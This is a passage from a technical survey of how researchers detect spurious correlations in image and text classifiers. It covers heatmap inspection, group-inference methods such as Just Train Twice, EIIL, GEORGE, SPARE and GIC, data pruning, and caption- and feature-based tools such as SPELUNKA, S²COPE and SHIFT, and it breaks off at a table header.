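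A machine-learning researcher then went through all 1,000 classes, marking a component as spurious only if the synthetic picture mainly showed something outside the class, all five of the training images that activated it most contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours altogether, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person reviewed only those 337, so the review could remove false alarms but not recover components the first person had missed. It left 322 spurious components, in 230 classes.

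The total is lower than the 630 features in the extended Salient ImageNet, but Singla and Feizi counted any feature that lies outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues counted only what they call harmful features, which can make the network predict the class when the object is absent. In a comparison on the same network, the components used by Neuhaus and colleagues included the bird feeder, but the top five single units did not.

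They confirmed their findings with ordinary photographs. From a collection of nine million images, they retrieved those that most strongly activated a spurious component and kept the ones without the class object. Four models classified pictures of graffiti as freight cars and pictures of eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures had bees on them, and the models still classified them as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

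From such pictures they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 spurious features. They scored each model by its AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher class probability to a random picture of the real object than to a random picture with only the spurious feature. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that ignores the feature should get close to 1. The network they had searched averaged 0.630. A stronger model of the time, ConvNeXt-L, averaged 0.803 when trained only on the 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The larger version has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags, which may explain part of the gain.

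These scores probably make some models look worse than others for reasons mostly unrelated to spurious features. An image could enter the test set only if at least two of four specific classifiers got it wrong, which lowers the scores of those four and perhaps of similar models.

### Why backgrounds suit the method

Most of the attributes in these studies are backgrounds or objects near the main one, such as snow, water, hurdles and feeders. They are easy to find by eye because they occupy a region of the picture, have everyday names, and are known not to define the main object. People can also check a suspicion by replacing them, though any of these conditions can fail.

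**They occupy a region.** A heatmap can only point to a place. When the attribute has one, researchers can even measure how much a model relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box around an object by the average inside it, counting only pixels that supported the answer:

$$\mu=\frac{\text{average relevance outside the box}}{\text{average relevance inside the box}}$$

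The older model had high values for boats and aeroplanes, which it classified largely by water and sky. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Attributes such as lighting have no specific location in an image. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), the main spurious features of one face classifier included exposure, light intensity and face width. A heatmap that highlights the whole face doesn't show which of these is responsible. Follicle size is hard to identify for a similar reason, because a heatmap for it would highlight the follicle, which is where a correct model should look anyway. Singla and Feizi warn that their own method may miss signals without a location, such as gender and race.

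A heatmap can miss a spurious attribute even when the attribute occupies a specific part of the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions back to particular regions of particular training images and found shortcuts based on small patches that conventional heatmaps had missed.

**Backgrounds have everyday names.** A person who sees a heatmap over snow can say "snow", and someone else can check other pictures for it. Automatic captions depend on such words too. The blue borders around the aeroplanes are harder to name because they aren't part of the scene, and a viewer could easily take them for sky. Sometimes the name is vague. *UNBOX* (2026), which inspects generated images, heatmaps and lists of words, found that a model associated "baseball player" mostly with outdoor sport in general and confused the class with soccer. "Outdoor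 sport" describes the problem, but it would be hard to label every photograph by it.

**People know that backgrounds don't define the object.** Singla and Feizi could use crowd workers because most people know that water isn't part of a duck. The follicle task requires training. A growing follicle should be identified by the layers of granulosa cells around the egg. Someone who didn't know this might reasonably expect a growing follicle to be large and see nothing wrong with a model that uses size.

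Judging whether a feature is spurious can also be difficult with familiar objects. In an eyeglasses task in *Feature-Aware Test Generation*, several clusters of supposedly spurious features had heatmaps centred on the glasses, and it was unclear from inspection whether the features were spurious.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that human inspection doesn't scale and replaces it with a rule. A concept counts as spurious if it strongly influences the model's score for a class but rarely appears with that class in less biased data. To approximate such data, the researchers combined images from three collections. Their examples are again freight cars and hummingbirds. The rule saves labour, but someone still has to decide which data are less biased. The rule would also probably miss an attribute like the water around a drake, since ducks are often on water.

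**People can replace backgrounds.** A heatmap can suggest that a model relies on the background, and changing the background can test this. *Noise or Signal* (2020) did so systematically by pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both sets of pictures contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them should reflect the background itself. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) used a simpler control, with objects on plain black, plain white or random noise.

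Editing has drawbacks even for backgrounds. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that blacking out an object leaves its outline, from which a model can still recognise it. This is one reason they searched for real photographs instead. Other attributes are much harder to edit. For example, you can't remove a person's gender from a portrait without changing the rest of the image.

Without a successful intervention, it can be unclear whether a model relies on an attribute that people can easily see. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports on an attention head, a component that determines which parts of an image a model combines, that focused on the printed text in 62% of clinical chest X-rays. Text in the corner of an X-ray is easy to see and name, and is clearly not a disease. But when the researchers disabled this head and two others like it, they found no statistically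 significant effect on the model's output (p = 0.532). They think the information about the text is spread too widely through the model for removing three heads to be enough. It's also possible that the model attends to the text without relying on it much. The researchers propose training on X-rays with the text removed as a next step, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

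## How do algorithms split the data into groups when no group labels exist?

Looking for spurious attributes by eye takes hours and only works if somebody recognises what they see. Group inference avoids this by having an algorithm guess each training example's group from a model's errors, outputs or internal representations. A second round of training then gives the rarer groups more weight. Researchers mostly want a better classifier, so they judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the inferred groups also reveal the spurious attribute.

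### Using a first model's errors

The simplest method is Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues. The first model trains for only a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data), and its mistakes form an error set $E$. The second model then minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y)$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of times each error counts.

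Suppose the first model on Waterbirds has learned the background and nothing else. It makes exactly 240 errors, the images in the two rare groups. Let each of them count 19 times:

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 19 | 3,496 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 19 | 1,064 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1 | 1,057 |

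Each kind of bird now appears about equally often on land and on water. The background rule was right for 95% of the original images but is right for only 50% of the weighted ones, so the second model can lower its loss only by using the bird. No one had to specify background as an attribute. However, 19 is the right weight only because 95% of the birds have their usual background, a figure that someone without group labels wouldn't know.

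A real first model is messier. Liu and colleagues report that their error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and that these made up 19.1% of the set. Together with the proportions they give for the other groups, this works out at about 257 images:

| Group | Errors of a background-only model | Actual error set (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 |
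| Waterbirds on water | 0 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 0 | 4 |

More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. The team suspects this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the set for a random one from the same group barely changed accuracy (86%), so the mix of groups seems to matter more than the particular images. Ordinary training reached 72.6%, and a method with full group labels reached 91.4%.

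The first stage also has to stop at the right time, because a network makes mistakes of all kinds early in training and may eventually classify every training image correctly, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and stopping much earlier or later did not. Updating the error set frequently during the second stage did not help either. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50.

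### Choosing the split that most violates invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the idea that a core feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment. Their method, EIIL, takes a trained reference model $\Phi$ and looks for two environments in which the model's outputs relate to the label as differently as possible. Each example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The algorithm leaves the reference model alone and adjusts these probabilities to maximise

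$$C(\Phi,q)=\big\|\nabla_{w}\,\tilde R^{e}(w\Phi,q)\big\|\ \text{at } w=1,\qquad \tilde R^{e}(\Phi,q)=\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)$$

The number $w$ multiplies the model's outputs, so the gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the outputs became slightly more or less confident. A model that relies on the background would do better with more confidence in an environment where the background always matches the bird, and with less confidence in one where it never does. Sorting the images into these two environments therefore makes the gradients large.

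For a simplified case with two-valued features, Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious attribute, an optimal split puts the examples where the attribute matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Waterbirds, this gives environments of 4,555 and 240 images, the same division that Just Train Twice makes with a background-only model.

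But other splits can be just as good by the same measure. The paper gives an approximate version of the objective, which puts examples with similar outputs into bins $b$ and codes the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$:

$$\sum_b\Big(\sum_{i\in b}y_i\,q_i(e_1)-\sum_{i\in b}y_i\,q_i(e_2)\Big)^2$$

A background-only model has two bins, one for water and one for land. In the water bin, putting the waterbirds in the first environment and the landbirds in the second makes the bracket as large as possible, 1,057 + 184 = 1,241. In the land bin, the same assignment gives 56 + 3,498 = 3,554, and the reverse gives −3,554, which has the same square. The objective therefore scores both arrangements equally. Reversing the assignment in the land bin sorts the images by whether the background fits the bird, while using the same assignment in both bins just separates waterbirds from landbirds, which the labels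 already did.

The method still helped in practice. Creager and colleagues used the inferred environments as the groups for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), Sagawa and colleagues' training method, which minimises the loss in the worst-performing group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when group DRO used the true groups. Most images from the two rare groups ended up in the same environment. Partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, and the team suspects this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour early in training.

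### Clustering what the model has learned

Just before answering, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, and its answer depends only on that list. If two groups had the same distribution of lists, the network would do equally well on both. So if it does much worse on one group, the distributions must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the groups should be to separate. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to justify a method called GEORGE.

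GEORGE trains an ordinary model, compresses the list of numbers it computes for each example to a few dimensions, and clusters the results separately within each class so that the clusters don't just repeat the class labels. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, so GEORGE also divides the data more finely, keeps the small clusters that score well and discards the rest. It then trains a second model with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups.

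The clusters contained most of the rare examples, along with many others. On Waterbirds, the best-matching cluster contained 91% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds made up only 19% of the cluster. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious attribute. Its best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, who made up 14% of the cluster.

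When Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from a different network, pretrained on a massive image collection, blond men made up 93% of one cluster. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.3% with these clusters and 53.7% with the original ones. The pretrained network's representations did worse on the other datasets, though, so it isn't obvious in advance which representations to use.

Clusters can also help detect a problem before anyone retrains the model. The ordinary Waterbirds model had an overall accuracy of 97.3%, but only 76.8% in its worst cluster and 63.3% in the true worst group.

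### Separating examples early in training

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out when a network's outputs should separate the groups. They analysed a simple two-layer network in which every example consists of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and some noise. In the first steps of training, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

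$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\quad\text{(core)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\quad\text{(spurious)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class. For waterbirds and water, the counts are 1,113 for the core feature and 1,057 − 184 = 873 for the spurious one. If the theorem applied directly to these images, the water would have more influence than the bird once its squared strength $\|v_s\|^2$ was about 1.3 times the bird's. A background that fills most of the picture could plausibly be that strong.

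During this stage, the outputs for waterbirds on water move quickly towards "waterbird" while the outputs for waterbirds on land lag behind, so an algorithm can tell the two groups apart. A second theorem shows that, at a slightly later stage, the network's output for the majority will depend almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature.

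SPARE clusters the model's outputs within each class, usually after only one or two epochs of training. It then samples examples from small clusters more often and large clusters less often. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, and it took about as long as ordinary training.

### Comparing with a second dataset

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, bring in a second dataset with a different mix of groups. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to produce a guess $\hat a$ at the value of the spurious attribute. The ideal guess maximises

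$$I(y;\hat a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

The first term is the mutual information between the guess and the label in the training data. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the relation between guess and label differs between the two datasets. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with water show a waterbird, compared with only 22% in the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced. A guess based on the water therefore makes both terms large. A guess based on the bird itself makes the first term even larger but adds nothing to the second.

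The comparison data can be a validation set or unlabelled test images. Han and Zou also describe making a comparison set from the training data by sampling a first model's errors and correct answers in different proportions. This is convenient but adds no outside information, and the result presumably inherits the first model's weaknesses. A separate dataset is more like the environment labels discussed earlier, but it helps only if the core feature relates to the label in the same way in both sets.

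GIC found more than 60% of the minority examples on all four datasets and more than 80% on three of them. On CelebA, 91.7% of the faces it misassigned were short-haired women grouped with the men, and the rest were long-haired men grouped with the women. The attribute it learned there may therefore have been closer to hair length than to gender, in which case "men" would be a slightly inaccurate label for the group. On Waterbirds, it tended to mistake water scenes with prominent trees for land.

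### The assumption behind the split

Except for GIC, which uses comparison data, these methods all assume that a network learns the spurious attribute faster or more strongly than the core feature. Just Train Twice needs a first model that fails where the attribute misleads, and EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the attribute. GEORGE needs the attribute to shape the network's representations, and SPARE needs it to dominate the outputs within the first epochs. Any method needs some assumption, because inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is spurious.

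Environment inference did badly in the earlier test where a digit's colour was the core feature. Creager and colleagues produced a similar failure with shape as the core feature throughout. They first flipped 25% of the labels at random, so that shape matched the label 75% of the time and colour matched it 85% of the time. Ordinary training relied on colour, while EIIL worked well, reaching 68.4% accuracy on test images where the colours were mostly reversed.

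When fewer than 10% of the labels were flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did. Ordinary training then did well, and EIIL failed because its reference model had learned the shape. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every level of label noise. So the search for environments worked, but only someone who already knew about the colour could have supplied that model.

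### What the inferred groups capture

Yang and colleagues compared the groups that three methods inferred on CelebA to the 40 attributes that annotators had marked on each photograph. They used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated. SPARE's groups corresponded mainly to gender, the spurious attribute, while the groups from Just Train Twice and EIIL corresponded mainly to blond hair, the class being predicted.

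Figures that Liu and colleagues published three years earlier support the same conclusion. Blond people appear in 15% of the CelebA training images, but by these figures they made up roughly 86% of the error set, and blond men made up only 9.4% of it. Someone who looked through the error set would mostly see blond women and might conclude that the model had trouble with blond hair.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 81.1%. Blond men, the worst group, belong to a rare class as well as a rare group, so giving extra weight to all blond people also helps blond men. A rise in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated the spurious attribute.

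On a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, EIIL put the images the reference model had classified correctly in one environment and those it had misclassified in the other, in every class. Yang and colleagues warn that in realistic data the misclassified images are likely to include outliers and mislabelled images, and that giving these more weight can do harm. On this dataset, EIIL lowered accuracy both overall and on the rare groups they checked.

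### Two criteria for a useful split

Even a split that follows a spurious attribute perfectly may not be enough for a method to learn features that are invariant across the inferred groups. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two criteria that a split must meet for this, assuming that the core and spurious features are independent given the label.

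They call the first criterion falsity exposure. If any function $h$ of the spurious features $X_s$ relates to the label $Y$ in the same way in every group, it must be useless for predicting the label:

$$P(Y\mid h(X_s),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_s),g')\ \text{for all groups } g,g'\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(Y\mid h(X_s))=P(Y)$$

Otherwise the method would mistake $h$ for a core feature and keep it. The second criterion, label balance, requires each group to have the same proportion of each label. If one group were mostly waterbirds, even webbed feet would predict "waterbird" with a different probability in that group, and the method would penalise this core feature for varying between groups.

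The ideal Waterbirds split meets both criteria. The background always matches the bird in one group and never in the other, and waterbirds make up 23% of each group.

The split fails when the data contain a second spurious attribute. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and a photographer's tag matches it 80% of the time, independently of the background within each kind of bird. If a first model relies on both attributes, its predictions will match the background when the background and tag disagree, because the background is more reliable. The model's errors are then the 5% of images with a misleading background. But the tag matches the label in 80% of the images in both groups, the errors and the rest. Its relation to the label therefore looks invariant across the groups, so the final classifier will use it.

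Chen and colleagues prove that this happens in general when one attribute is stronger than the other. They also built a test using handwritten digits with a spurious colour and a spurious patch, where label noise limited the best possible accuracy to about 75%. When they chose among models by ordinary validation accuracy, EIIL got 50.6%, the same as ordinary training. Using the true majority and minority groups instead of the inferred ones gave 50.7%, so more accurate inference wouldn't have helped.

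Another method divides the data into bands until the reference model's output no longer predicts the label within a band, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. It scored 62.5%. With test-like data to choose the model, it scored 67.5% and EIIL scored 63.6%, a smaller advantage than before.

Groups can have unbalanced labels in real data too. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The ratio between two of these labels was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. On a separate set of sentence pairs where the usual shortcut fails, EIIL scored 65.4%, hardly better than ordinary training at 64.9%, while the method with balanced labels scored 69.1%.

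### When the spurious signal is weak

In the usual benchmarks, about 95% of a class has the spurious attribute. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied much rarer attributes. They trained a classifier to tell men from women on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses. The network learned to associate glasses with men, and its accuracy on women with glasses dropped considerably.

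Group inference fails here because the first model handles men with and without glasses similarly. Most of the men don't wear glasses, so the network has to learn other features of men's faces, and those features also work for the men with glasses. Its errors fall on both groups. Mulchandani and Kim found this even when half of the men wore glasses. Just Train Twice and similar methods make the groups easier to separate by training the first model with stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the network simple), but this didn't help here. In the hair-colour task, the same check showed a clear difference between examples with and without the spurious attribute.

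They then examined which training examples teach a network the shortcut. For this they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network on the unaltered pictures and, early in training, measured how difficult each one was:

$$\text{difficulty}(x)=\|p(w,x)-y\|_2$$

This is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities $p(w,x)$ and the correct answer $y$, written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. They drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 pictures from one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training data). In one version these were the 100 easiest pictures in the class, and in the other the 100 hardest. To see whether a new network had learned the shortcut, they added the line to every test picture of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

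With the line on the easiest pictures, the network misclassified almost none of them, but with the line on the hardest, it misclassified almost all. In the easy version, the network picked up the line at first but stopped relying on it later in training, while in the hard version its reliance stayed or grew. For pictures of intermediate difficulty, the effect grew more than proportionally with difficulty. This is probably because training reduces the total loss. An easy picture soon contributes little to the loss, so the line can't lower it much further, but for a hard picture the line may be the easiest way to get the right answer.

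A test with text had the same outcome. Mulchandani and Kim removed all MultiNLI pairs that contained negation words, then added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% when it was added to the 100 easiest contradictions, and 1.0% when it was added to the 100 hardest.

This suggests that deleting a few hard examples could prevent the shortcut. In the eyeglasses task, removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing up to 97% of the easiest made no difference. (The paper's appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 without, so these runs apparently used the version in which half of the men wore them.) Choosing those men required knowing who wore glasses, but deleting the hardest examples in each class without that knowledge also improved accuracy on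 women with glasses. In another task, the same procedure, without any tuning, reduced the number of dog sleds that a network classified as skis, which also tend to appear in snow.

Deleting hard examples works only for weak signals. A weak attribute doesn't make an example noticeably easier, so examples that have it, such as men with glasses, are spread evenly from easy to hard, and deleting the hardest removes some of them. A strong attribute makes examples easier, so the hardest are mainly those without it, such as waterbirds on land. Deleting these would remove the images that contradict the shortcut. For strong signals, Mulchandani and Kim therefore delete the hardest examples only within groups that have the spurious attribute. This reached 90.9% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, but it requires group labels for the training data.

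Of the two approaches that need no group labels in training, Just Train Twice repeats hard examples and pruning deletes them. Someone who hasn't identified the spurious attribute probably doesn't know how strong its signal is either. The paper shows that weak and strong signals are distributed differently over easy and hard examples, but seeing the difference requires attribute labels.

### Which methods still need group labels

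Researchers usually tune the settings of Just Train Twice and some other methods on a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds.

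The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as each method's own paper reports it.

| Method | Basis of the split | Ordinary training | With inferred groups | Group labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Errors of a first model | 72.6% | 86.7% | Yes |
| EIIL | Greatest violation of invariance | 60.3% | 78.7% | Yes, partly through settings from earlier work |
| GEORGE | Clusters of representations | 63.3% | 76.2% | No |
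| SPARE | Clusters of early outputs | 62.6% | 91.6% | Yes, but optional |
| GIC | Comparison with a second dataset | 62.6% | 86.3% | Yes, to decide how long to train |

Small differences between scores in this table mean little, because the papers trained their models differently. For example, Han and Zou report 77.2% for EIIL, while Yang and colleagues report 83.5%. Still, GEORGE has the lowest score and is the only method in the table that used no group labels at all, which suggests that part of the others' advantage may come from tuning with group labels.

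These methods don't identify the attribute that separates the groups, so a person still has to look at them. Sohoni and colleagues did this for a model that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The clusters separated benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch from those without one. Patches appeared in 48% of the benign images and made them very easy to classify. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.922 on images without patches. In most runs, the benign images without patches split further, and in one of the resulting clusters at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others. The patches are obvious when the images are side by side, but the need for a biopsy is a fact about the diagnosis and would be hard to see in the photographs.

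Yang and colleagues also had to inspect clusters by eye, because their nine-class ImageNet test had no group labels. They looked at SPARE's clusters from a few early epochs and noticed that the model was classifying many frogs as insects. One of the two insect clusters showed insects on green leaves, and heatmaps confirmed that the model was relying on the leaves. They had to identify this cue before they could label the backgrounds by hand and measure how well each method found the rare groups. SPARE found 92.8% of the minority examples, GEORGE 85.4%, Just Train Twice 82.6% and EIIL 78.8%.

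## Can other models name the attribute for us?

Other models can often propose a name for a spurious attribute, but a person usually has to decide whether it is irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues had to look through clusters of insect photographs before they noticed the green leaves. A captioning model could have described each photograph in words, mentioning the leaves, and a program could have counted how often they came up.

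### Names from captions

One way to name the attribute is to have a model caption every image. A second program extracts candidate attributes from the captions, and a statistical test selects those associated with the label or with a classifier's errors. If the captions mentioned trees for 70% of the waterbirds that a classifier gets wrong and 3% of those it gets right, a person who saw "trees" at the top of the resulting list would suspect the background. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, B2T, which extracts keywords from the captions of misclassified images.

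Another option is to slice the data first and name the slices afterwards. *FACTS* (Yenamandra et al., 2023) trains a classifier with strong regularisation to amplify its reliance on the spurious attribute, then divides each class into slices using that classifier's internal representations. Slices where the usual correlation fails should stand out, and each description only has to cover images that have already been grouped together. But like most group inference, this assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature.

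### SPELUNKA: comparing search results with the whole collection

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use captions to study image search. The search relies on a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A search for "expensive" among photographs of televisions has no correct answer, so there are no errors to caption. The method compares the top results with the whole collection instead:

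1. A captioning model describes every image.
2. A language model turns each caption into a list of objects and descriptions, such as "smartphone" or "brick wall".
3. A clustering program merges entries with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television".
4. The vision-language model ranks the images for the search term.
5. For each entry $e$, the program compares its share of the top results with its share of the collection:

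$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The program normally reports an entry only if the difference is at least five percentage points and does not reach zero when the images are resampled 1,000 times. The lists are rough and include some vague words. For a picture of a thatched hut, the language model extracted "side" and "area" as well as "thatched" and "bucket".

In a collection of portraits, the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among one model's top results for "person" than in the collection as a whole, and the share of smiling people was 12.3 points higher. Parent and colleagues could check 15 such differences, from several models, on a second collection of faces. Fourteen went in the same direction, so most of them probably come from the models rather than from one set of photographs. The sizes were less stable, and for one model the difference for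 "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

The team also planted an attribute by turning half of the television photographs grey. None of the top 20 results for "expensive" was grey, and the method ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest association. A heatmap can't mark greyness because it has no specific location in a photograph, but a captioner can describe it in everyday words.

The test on Waterbirds is less convincing. The method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent entries, which shows only that the captions mention backgrounds, not that the method can connect those backgrounds with a kind of bird.

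As a broader test, the team used the 16 entries with the largest differences to predict which images a model would rank in the top 5%. The average AUC over six searches was 0.93. For jewellery, the AUC was 0.93 with 16 entries, compared with 0.80 for the best of four other methods, but it fell to 0.56 with two entries. These figures show that the entries describe what the model favours, but not whether favouring it is a mistake. Parent and colleagues say their tool can't replace human judgement about that.

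### Errors in the captions

A captioner makes mistakes of its own. Let $\alpha$ be the share of images with an attribute whose captions mention it, and $\beta$ the share of images without the attribute whose captions mention it anyway. Parent and colleagues show that the expected difference is then

$$E[\Delta_{\text{observed}}]=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

Suppose 30% of all portraits and 50% of the top results show a smile, and the captions mention a smile for 60% of the smiling faces and 10% of the others. The observed difference is then (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points, which is half the true difference but in the right direction. If the captions never mention an attribute, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, so the observed difference is zero however strongly the model relies on that attribute.

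The derivation allows the captioner to be better at some attributes than others, but it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top results as for the rest, which could easily be false. Suppose half of the people smile in both groups, and the captioner mentions 80% of smiles in close-ups but only 40% in other pictures. If every top result is a close-up but only half of the collection is, "smiling" will appear in 40% of the top captions and 30% of all captions. The method would show a ten-point preference for smiles that doesn't exist. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioners, which is some reassurance, although the captioners may well share this kind of bias.

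Chance also matters, because the top results are a small sample. With $k$ top results out of $n$ images, the paper proves that the observed difference lies within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\log\tfrac4\delta}$$

of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and 95% confidence, this is about 15 percentage points, three times the usual reporting threshold. The bound covers the worst case and the resampling test is less strict, but the smaller differences still deserve some caution.

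### S²COPE: training the captioner

A general captioner may leave out the details that matter in a specialised collection. Xiang and colleagues therefore train the describing model on unlabelled images. It writes 16 descriptions of each picture, and CLIP, a separate vision-language model that stays fixed, scores them:

$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c\cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

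Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are the lists of numbers CLIP computes for description $c$ and picture $x$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score responds to differences. The sum runs over a batch of 1,300 pictures. A description scores well if it fits its own picture better than it fits the others. Training then makes high-scoring descriptions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle runs ten times.

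The team trained the model on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it to 29,967 pictures of skin lesions. Many of the benign lesions have coloured patches beside them, like those Sohoni and colleagues found in their clusters. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had given it the names of any artefacts or marked the patches.

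Xiang and colleagues used these phrases to flag 6,463 training images. Of the flagged images, 95.5% had a patch (the precision), and the flags caught 83.4% of all images with patches (the recall). The team removed the flagged images and retrained a simple classifier. They then inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. Filtering reduced the share of these pictures in which the patch caused an error from 74.9% to 59.9%. The shortcut weakened but persisted, perhaps partly because about 1,200 images with patches remained in the training data, judging by the precision and recall.

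The team used labels for the patches to choose the ten groups of phrases to filter on. Without those labels, someone would have to read the phrases and pick out the ones about stickers, which would probably be easy in this case. The comparison used the same trained describing model before and after filtering, so it doesn't show whether an untrained model would have missed the patches.

The paper's ratings of description quality are weak evidence of how well the descriptions would help someone find spurious attributes. Ten volunteers preferred the trained model's descriptions to the untrained model's 96.41% of the time, but they had been told to treat information about the background as low quality. The paper also counts "photographic filler" among the uninformative phrases that training suppresses, though someone looking for spurious attributes might want to know about the lighting or the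 camera angle.

### SHIFT: reading the features inside a classifier

A caption may name an attribute that the classifier ignores. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start from the classifier's own computation instead. Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a list of numbers $x$ inside a model as a sum of features:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

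Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$. Most features have zero strength on any given input. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the features don't capture. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The task in the experiment was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. This case is harder than the bird example because the data contain no rare groups for an algorithm to find, and a classifier that relies only on gender makes no training errors.

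Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time. To find out why, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on each training example would change if a feature were switched off:

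$$\text{effect}_i(x)=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x),\qquad m(x)=-\log C(y\mid x)$$

Here $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Computing each feature's effect exactly would take too long, so the researchers approximated it from gradients. Sixty-seven features had effects above the threshold. For each one, they read passages from a general text collection that activated it, and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They then switched off the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.

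| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
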